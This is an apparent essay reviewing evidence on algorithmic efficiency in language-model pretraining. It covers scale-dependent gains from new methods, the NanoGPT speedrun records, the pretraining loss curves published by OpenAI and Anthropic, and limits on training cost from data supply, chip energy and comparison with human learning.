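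The gains from a new architecture don't always grow with the size of the training run. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new sparse design with an ordinary mixture of experts and reports gains of 1.13 to 1.29 times, with no trend across four sizes. By contrast, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes designs whose gains over standard Transformers increase with compute. One of these designs enlarges the model during training.

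Research on optimisers shows that differences in tuning can easily look like scale dependence. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that the advantage of Muon and similar methods over AdamW shrinks as models grow, and that correcting one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe can double its speed. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) instead found a steady gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times, as summarised in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), provided that researchers adjust the settings properly for each model size. Careful teams disagree about how the gain changes with scale even for such well-studied methods, so estimates of that change for a neglected method like the LSTM deserve even less confidence.

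Some gains from better data shrink with scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five common filters to 670 million tokens of raw web text and trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times. The smallest models did best on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw text, because the filters had also removed useful material. Filtering is still useful today, since Mohri and colleagues predict that with a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would become the better choice only at about 10^30 FLOP. But the best filter becomes looser well before that. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that small runs did best with only the top 3% of the text, and predicts that at 10^23 FLOP developers should keep the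 best 10% of one text collection and the best 30% of another.

### An earlier attempt to sort the inventions

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed dividing inventions into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every size, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. They put the Transformer in the second group and used translation results published in 2017 to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 90-fold at the size of the smaller Transformer in that comparison. The two estimates agree reasonably well given that their baselines differ, since at least one of the older translation systems combined several non-LSTM models.

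Sanderson and colleagues also tested several inventions on small versions of GPT-2. A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which stores less for each token | 0.67 | 0.93 |
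| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The researchers see this as support for their division, but the results support only half of it. The last two changes do improve with size, though neither becomes useful. The first two should help equally at every size, but they lose much of their benefit when the model doubles in size. Two sizes and short runs can't establish a trend, and the measurements are noisy. For example, FlashAttention alone scored 1.06 on the smaller model, although it leaves the mathematics of training unchanged. It is useful to ask which group each invention belongs in, but these experiments don't settle that.

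### What this means for smaller developers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped large developers far more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that a decade of better methods reduced the compute needed by perhaps a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give over the same time. At the frontier, they estimate a reduction by a factor of thousands.

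This contrast exaggerates the problem for serious entrants to the field. A single modern chip performs 10^16 FLOP in about 25 seconds. DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run for V3 used hundreds of times more compute than the 2023 run in the MIT calculation. A company with a few million dollars can therefore train at a large enough scale to get nearly all of the benefit of the Transformer.

A steeper slope still increases the disadvantage of having fewer chips than a rival. With the LSTM's exponent, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute has a removable loss 36% higher than the leader's. With the modern Transformer's exponent, it is 53% higher. Mixture-of-experts models also increase the disadvantage. By Tian and colleagues' formula, a hundredfold difference in compute between developers of these models has the same effect as a 160-fold difference between developers of dense models.

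Scale dependence can make it easier for a follower to match an older model. In the example at the start of this section, the steeper method needs 10^20 FLOP to match an old run of 5 × 10^20, a fivefold reduction, and 10^24 FLOP to match one of 3.2 × 10^25, a 32-fold reduction. The reduction grows with the size of the old run, but the follower still needs enough compute to reach the scale where the steeper method helps.

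Finding such methods is harder for a small developer than using them. A developer that could afford only the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' two models would have seen sparse attention nearly double the cost of training, and might well have dropped the idea. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described the opposite problem, in which many ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones. A developer with more compute can avoid both errors by testing each idea at several sizes, while smaller developers have to wait for it to publish the results or for someone to rediscover them.

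The same distinction matters for attempts to limit AI development by restricting computing power. Sanderson and colleagues argue that limits on chip exports can slow progress but can't stop it, because some inventions help at any scale. Forethought is more optimistic about capping the size of training runs. If many of the past gains appeared only because runs kept growing, methods would improve more slowly under a fixed cap than the historical rate suggests, so the cap would hold back the most capable models for longer.

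## Are the efficiency gains running out?

Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to the Transformer (2017) and the Chinchilla proportions (2022). If progress depends on rare inventions of that size, it could slow for years between them, and followers would have to wait longer to match an older model cheaply. A public contest shows how quickly people can still speed up the training of one small model. For the largest models, the best evidence is the loss data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026.

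### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, contestants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model is trained on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on text it has not seen, which means it typically gives the right token a probability of about 4%. The original code trained a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. A second track starts from a 350-million-parameter model and has a target loss of 2.92. Contestants publish the code for each record so others can build on it.

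By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records on the main track and cut the training time 31-fold.

| Date | Record time | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | $12.00 |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | $6.64 |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | $1.33 |
| Mid-January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | $0.80 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | $0.38 |

The record time halved about every two months during the first eight months, but only once over the next 14 months. The average training speedup per record also fell, from about 15% for the first 20 records to about 1.3% for the next 57.

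This slowdown is weak evidence of exhaustion, because the contest began far behind the state of the art. The original code resembled a design from 2019, and contestants spent the first months adding already published techniques, such as rotary position codes. Only one of the first 20 records, which introduced the Muon optimiser, used an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later records. The later pace, about 1.9-fold a year, is therefore a better guide to how quickly new ideas arrive. It is slower than most estimates for large models, but still nearly a doubling each year.

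Most of the total speedup still came from borrowed ideas. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3 times, and new inventions 1.6 times. Many of the changes were also easy to make. One contestant cut the record by 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention. Simple and moderately difficult changes together made training 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of about 1.5. Classifying the changes involves some judgement, and a simple change may depend on years of work by the people who wrote the library it uses.

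Muon is the contest's best-known contribution to large models. Moonshot and DeepSeek adopted it, and Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5. Contestants have kept inventing new methods since. The 58th record introduced a form of attention with no clear precedent, and the 62nd introduced a way to give the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens with little extra computation. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person.

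Whitfill estimates that training on the same hardware has become 707 times faster since the original GPT-2 of 2019, while Gundlach estimates that the cost has fallen about 75-fold. They agree more closely on the number of operations, which both think has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or about 33 over seven years. The remaining factor of about 20 in Whitfill's figure must have come from getting more operations per second out of the chips, for instance with 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention.

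### What a small contest can't show

All contestants in the speedrun train on the same text, so it excludes gains from better data, which may be the largest source of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a small-scale experiment in which newer text saved about three times as much compute as newer training recipes. Patel and Han add that these gains could run out, because developers can filter a fixed collection of text only so far. Further gains may then depend on whether synthetic text can enlarge the supply without making models worse. They have no particular reason to think it can't, but they did not test it.

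The runs are also tiny. In 1.43 minutes, eight H100s can perform at most about 7 × 10^17 FLOP at 16-bit precision, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. Some tricks that help at this size will do nothing for a large model. A more serious problem may be that a run lasting a minute and a half gives contestants little reason to look for changes that keep much larger runs stable and within memory limits.

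The list of records also contains only successes, so it would not show whether contestants now have to try ten times as many ideas to find one that works.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. He accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. He wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

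OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Code is usually more predictable than prose, which is one reason the losses are far below the 1.97 predicted for Chinchilla. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In 2026 the loss fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the 2026 model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

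METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, responded two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Even the slower rate overstates progress in the middle of the period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months apart. The first line takes three and a half years to fall that much. After GPT-4, the loss hardly changed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better, but sustained improvement began only with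 GPT-5.3.

Pretraining at OpenAI was improving again within a few months of the end of 2025, although these figures could reasonably have suggested at the time that it had stopped. Raschka (2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*) had rejected the idea of a plateau throughout 2025, when reinforcement learning was attracting most of the attention. The flat stretch is also weak evidence about efficiency, because a developer that reaches the same loss with less compute has become more efficient.

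### Could the acceleration be a measurement artefact?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve came from how the company measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* links Ord to the specific objection that OpenAI tested its models on code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so their loss on code could fall quickly while their prediction of other text improved much less.

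Ivanov's own data suggest that this matters little. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well their base models predicted code, web text and a third mixture of material, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. He then used loss and release date to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The results hardly depended on which kind of text he used to measure loss.

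That reduces the worry but doesn't remove it for OpenAI. If the company sharply increased the share of code in its training data early in 2026, its models could have improved on code more than the open-weight models did. Also, if earlier OpenAI models wrote part of the code in the test set, newer ones may predict it unusually well.

A change in tokenization might also have distorted the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI began splitting text into tokens differently with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, and a longer token contains more to predict. If the new tokens covered 5% more text on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have shown a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The chart could therefore be missing some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the later acceleration look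 larger than it was. This wouldn't explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026, long after the switch.

### More compute or better methods?

If the acceleration is real, OpenAI may have used much more compute, found much better methods, or both. A chart of loss against date doesn't show which. More compute moves a developer further along its existing method's scaling curve, while a better method puts it on a different curve. Raschka asks for the missing chart of the same losses against training FLOP.

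GPT-4.5 allows a rough check, because outsiders generally believe that OpenAI trained it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Its loss was 0.876, which is 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. If every further tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by the same amount, getting from 0.876 to 0.76 would take more than three such increases, or over a thousand times as much compute. OpenAI's training runs can't have grown that much in less than two years. Compute alone would have to grow even more than this, because under a scaling law each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, and some of GPT-4.5's advantage presumably came from two years of better methods. On this evidence, better methods and data explain a large part of the fall.

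The check fails if GPT-4.5 made unusually poor use of its compute, which is possible. *gw's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user gw (2026), describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, about when METR's second line begins. gw's explanation is that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research together, and then used computing power that had accumulated in the meantime for several larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

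gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. The average rate fits it fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice the rate on METR's first line but only about a quarter of the rate on the second. If much of the recent fall was delayed progress, the steep part of the curve will not continue for long. The flat part would be just as poor a guide to the future.

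OpenAI could run an experiment to measure the improvement in its training methods separately from the effect of more compute. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. If the 2025 method would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the gain is 3.3-fold. Davidson guesses that companies calculate their gains this way. But this figure includes any extra benefit the new method gets from the larger run. To exclude that benefit, the company should also train a model with the 2026 method and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 method would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the method has improved 2.5-fold at constant compute.

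In this example, scale dependence inflates the yearly gain only from 2.5 to 3.3. The effect is much larger in comparisons that span many years, such as the one between Transformers and LSTMs, because training runs grow much more. Companies probably measure their gains every few months, and Davidson wants them to publish the results. He has heard rumours of 10-fold gains a year, but without the second calculation outsiders can't tell how much of such a gain would remain if training runs stopped growing.

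### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan responded with a chart of Anthropic's own losses since Claude 1 in 2023, which also fall over time. The last three points are for unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports a sharp drop in loss for the November model. That model also scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's overall measure of ability.

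*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, says that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own code. The second curve makes it less likely that pretraining progress in 2026 is limited to OpenAI's test set. It doesn't resolve the concern about code, since Anthropic's models may also train on more code than they used to.

Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He can see compute figures that outsiders can't, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute supports him. If most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, larger training runs can't explain most of their improvement. But his statement covers all abilities, including those that come from post-training, so it doesn't show how much the pretraining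 method alone improved. It also comes from one company, and gw's account of OpenAI gives delayed training runs a larger role.

Kaplan nevertheless thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. Efficiency could therefore keep rising at a steady rate even if each improvement became more expensive to find. The speedrun shows a milder version of this. It had almost three times as many records after January 2025 as before, but the later records produced a much smaller total speedup. Neither company's loss curve includes the cost of the experiments behind it, so a falling loss can't rule out diminishing returns to research.

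### Progress that loss doesn't capture

Pretraining loss ignores everything a model learns afterwards. oaoage's selection from Kaplan's data compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of overall ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 first, although o1 is more capable and o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

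Not all of this is strictly an efficiency gain, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute. But the comparison explains how OpenAI's models could improve so much between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining loss barely fell.

A developer can also change the loss without changing what the model can do. Kaplan warns that the training setup and the format of the test text can both change the loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its log-perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

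Ivanov also estimated how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among his 19 models, ECI scores at the same pretraining loss rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The scores of the best open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the improvement came from something other than lower loss. Besides better post-training methods, that half may include more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and he left out DeepSeek V4-Pro because it was too large for his machine.

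The gains from post-training vary by task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models and began to use more reinforcement learning. But one of its four measures, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

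*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong comment thread begun in 2024, later broke the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began to gain ECI points about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when its pretraining loss was almost flat. Anthropic's models sped up by about as much in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with development, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. Each company's progress was roughly linear both before and after its acceleration. On that reading, neither company's gains had started to run out, but each had sped up only once.

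## What known limits would put a floor under training cost?

Efficiency gains can continue for years, but they must end somewhere because training always takes some operations and chips always cost money. Physics sets a minimum for the energy that one operation uses on a given kind of chip. No one has derived a comparable minimum for the number of operations needed to reach a given ability, and most proposed limits describe what current methods need.

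### Diminishing returns

Under the scaling law, each improvement costs more than the one before. The constants in Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper behind the Chinchilla law, show how much more. The loss that training can remove is A/N^α + B/D^β. If a developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, these two terms keep a fixed ratio to each other, so halving their sum means halving both. Halving A/N^α takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving B/D^β takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it has to grow by a factor of

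2^(1/α + 1/β)

The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a smaller factor than the original ones. Two newer fits to different text, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) and *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), give factors of a similar size. The second fit is for models trained only on computer code.

| Fit | α | β | More parameters | More tokens | More compute |
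|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 7.7 times | 11.4 times | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 11.6 times | 4.9 times | 57 times |
| Luo and colleagues (code) | 0.485 | 0.298 | 4.2 times | 10.2 times | 43 times |

The next table starts from Chinchilla and applies the factor of 49 three times, using the prices from the earlier worked example. The last column gives the probability the model typically assigns to the right token.

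| Removable loss | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | Total loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 5.9 × 10^23 | $0.8 million | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| Half | 2.9 × 10^25 | $40 million | 1.90 | 15.0% |
| A quarter | 1.4 × 10^27 | $1.9 billion | 1.86 | 15.6% |
| An eighth | 6.8 × 10^28 | $95 billion | 1.84 | 15.9% |

This limit applies only to a developer who keeps using 2022 methods, because a better method has its own curve. If compute efficiency triples each year, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 49 in about three and a half years, so a developer with a constant budget would still get one halving in that time. Someone who fitted a curve to LSTMs in 2016 would have overestimated the cost of later progress with Transformers. Diminishing returns also raise the cost of improving on a model, but not the cost of matching one.

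Even for a single method, the curve is unreliable far beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run. The most pessimistic curves implied 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic ones for the same loss.

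Part of that spread comes from the usual fitting procedure, which often stops before it finds the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. The $95 billion in the table could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

### What the irreducible loss means

The constant E in the scaling law looks more like a fundamental limit. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that even an ideal predictor would have. No method can push average loss below the true entropy, however much a developer spends.

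Researchers never observe that entropy directly. They get E by extending a curve to infinite size, and the result depends on which curve they choose. Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on code. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.22, while a more flexible formula, in which the exponents change with model size, gave a floor of practically zero. The flexible formula fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%. It was also more accurate on three larger runs held back for testing, where the Chinchilla formula predicted losses 1.7% to 3.5% too high.

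The team offers a reason to expect a floor near zero. Almost any passage of 4,095 tokens appears only once in a training set, so the next token is fully determined within that set. This argument is weak because a passage with one continuation in the training data may have several plausible ones in new text. The better fit is stronger evidence, though it covers only models of up to 6.4 billion parameters.

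*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) assumes that loss on ordinary web text has a floor between 0.26 and 0.33. The paper measures loss per byte instead of per token, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has a loss of about 0.42 on that scale, which leaves between 0.09 and 0.16 to remove. These figures don't show whether the removable loss is closer to 0.09 or to nearly twice that.

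The lowest loss a model can reach also depends on how much context it has. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the standard result that more context never increases the entropy of the next token. A model that predicts the last page of a book from all the earlier pages can therefore reach a lower loss than one that uses only the preceding paragraph.

Most importantly, E limits how well a model can predict text, not how capable it can be. Much of the unpredictability in text doesn't matter in practice, such as whether a writer chose "big" or "large". Post-training can also teach a model to solve problems that no one has solved in writing. And since E is an amount of loss, it doesn't determine the least compute needed to get close to it.

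### Chip utilisation

The 100% limit on utilisation is certain, unlike E, and it leaves little to gain. Reaching it would improve efficiency by a factor of 2.5 in the earlier worked example, and by 3.8 even for the small IMU-1 run. At recent rates of progress, better training methods save as much in little more than a year.

The ceiling is lower still for systems that repeat the forward pass to save memory. Only 6 of every 8 operations then count as useful, so the useful share can't exceed 75%. But any such ceiling applies to one chip and one number format. Using a shorter format or a faster chip raises the peak, so operations could still get cheaper after reaching full utilisation.

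### The supply of human-written text

Halving the removable loss takes 5 to 11 times as many tokens, but the supply of text grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

The most detailed estimate of the stock of text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later updated with figures for 2024. They estimated that Google indexes about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, the median is 3,100 trillion.

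Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training once duplicates are removed. They then raised the total because a model can train on the same text several times, which they counted as equivalent to having up to 5 times as much text. Epoch AI's summary, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts the resulting usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The researchers expected developers to reach this limit between 2026 and 2032.

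Bengio and colleagues give a much lower estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and say models are already close to it. The two estimates presumably differ in what they count as high quality. Ten trillion tokens can't be a hard limit, since DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, though these totals may include repeated or synthetic text.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 270 times the 10^26 FLOP that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below. But many developers now use more tokens per parameter. At 60 per active parameter, the run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Nesov expects from Anthropic would need about 120 trillion tokens. The largest runs could therefore approach the 300 trillion limit in the next year or two. A follower that copies an older model would not approach it, because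 it needs no more text than the original did.

### Reading the same text again

How much the limit matters depends on how much models gain from training on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a 2026 paper on mixing scarce and plentiful text, summarizes earlier experiments on this. In those experiments, about four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. Further passes helped noticeably until about the 16th and stopped helping by the 40th.

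Larger models may benefit less from repeated text. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on text that they repeated or paraphrased, and worked out how much fresh text each extra token was worth. The benefit levelled off sooner for larger models. By their formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition helps a model of 600 million parameters at most as much as adding fresh text equal to 4 times the original. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the limit is 0.6 times the original.

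The second figure is extrapolated more than a hundredfold beyond the sizes they tested, so it is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the stock estimate's upward adjustment for repetition is too high for large models. Without any repetition, 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens is about 50 trillion to 200 trillion.

Repeating training data too many times can even harm a model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, a 2026 study of hundreds of small models, found that beyond some number of passes, which depends on the data, it is better to use the compute for a larger model. Stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, reduced the harm from repetition by about 70%.

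Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters both eventually made the model worse. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual amount, performance kept improving as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Ordinary training would need 5.2 times as much text to match the performance expected in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models.

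A single small model trained to imitate eight of these models kept 83% of the benefit. So developers can partly replace text with compute, and a shortage of text would raise costs rather than stop progress.

### Synthetic text

Text written by models could enlarge the supply, but the evidence depends on the kind of text. In mathematics and programming, developers can check a model's solutions automatically and discard the wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that where no such check exists, as in creative writing or strategic planning, errors can build up when models train on the output of earlier models.

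Qin and colleagues cite studies in which adding rephrased web pages made pretraining 3 to 10 times faster, but their own fit implies that paraphrases add almost nothing for models of 7 billion parameters or more. Both findings can be true, because a model may learn faster from clearly written pages when text is plentiful, even though rewriting one page 16 times adds few facts. Qin and colleagues also used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters to write the paraphrases, and they left the compute for generating them out of their totals. A stronger model might write more useful paraphrases but would need more compute.

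Images and video are another possible source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens of text. But developers would need better ways to train models on it, since a frame of video often holds less useful information than a paragraph.

### The energy cost of an operation

Under Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 running at full speed uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase roughly 250 million bits at the theoretical minimum.

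Conventional chips can't get close to the Landauer minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to store a bit reliably, and even a simple 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, probably more than the switching does in today's chips.

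The researchers put a plausible range on each quantity and combined thousands of random draws from those ranges. Their central estimate was 207 times the efficiency of the H100, with one standard deviation covering roughly 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics chips, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. The 10^26 FLOP run in the worked example uses 69 million chip-hours at 700 watts, or 49 million kilowatt-hours. That electricity costs $4.9 million, out of a rental cost of $139 million. On chips at the estimated limit, it would cost less than $25,000. Energy would become the main cost only if chips became extremely cheap, and even then better training methods could reduce the number of operations.

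The estimate applies only to digital chips similar to today's. It excludes analog chips, chips that compute inside memory, and reversible chips, which would recover most of their energy instead of releasing it as heat. Engineers may never make these designs practical for training, but the Landauer minimum doesn't rule them out, and reversible chips could in principle go below it.

Power supply is a separate limit that restricts the size of a training run rather than its cost per operation. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts on current trends. They expect planned construction in the United States to support runs of around 10 gigawatts, so power probably won't stop runs from growing before 2030.

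### How people learn

People show that a system can learn language from far fewer words than current models are trained on. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in 146 million words over 20 years, or about 180 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times as many.

This is close to the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues used. Even an unlimited number of their 300-million-parameter models, with the best settings they found, would only reach a loss of 3.27. At that loss, the models typically give the right token a probability of about 4%. No known training method produces anything like an adult's command of language from that much text. So unless the comparison leaves out something important, the need for trillions of tokens comes from current methods.

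One objection is that people learn from more than words. A child also sees, touches and moves things, and gets answers to questions, which together provide far more data than 180 million tokens. Sight can't be essential, since people born blind learn to speak fluently, but they still have touch, hearing and the ability to act. The comparison is also unfair to models because a model learns dozens of languages and more law, medicine and programming than any one person knows. A better method might reduce the text needed to learn to reason, but a model still can't know a fact that it has never seen and can't work out.

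Evolution is a more serious complication, because a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a model starts from random numbers. But the human genome is too small to hold a store of knowledge like a trained model's. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs hold at most 750 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. The genome is more likely to hold a good design for a learner. If so, evolution resembles the research that comes before a final training run. That research could be enormously expensive, but whoever found such a design could reuse it for every later model.

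The last objection is that learning from little text may take a lot of computation. Brains have something like 100 trillion synapses, far more than any model has parameters, and they may go over the same experience many times. Kim and colleagues reduced the amount of text they needed in much the same way, by using larger models and repeated passes. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and 10^15 FLOP per second is a common middle figure. The table gives the total over 20 years and the cost of the same number of operations on rented H100s.

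| Assumed speed of the brain | Total over 20 years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP per second | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | $9,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP per second | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | $900,000 |
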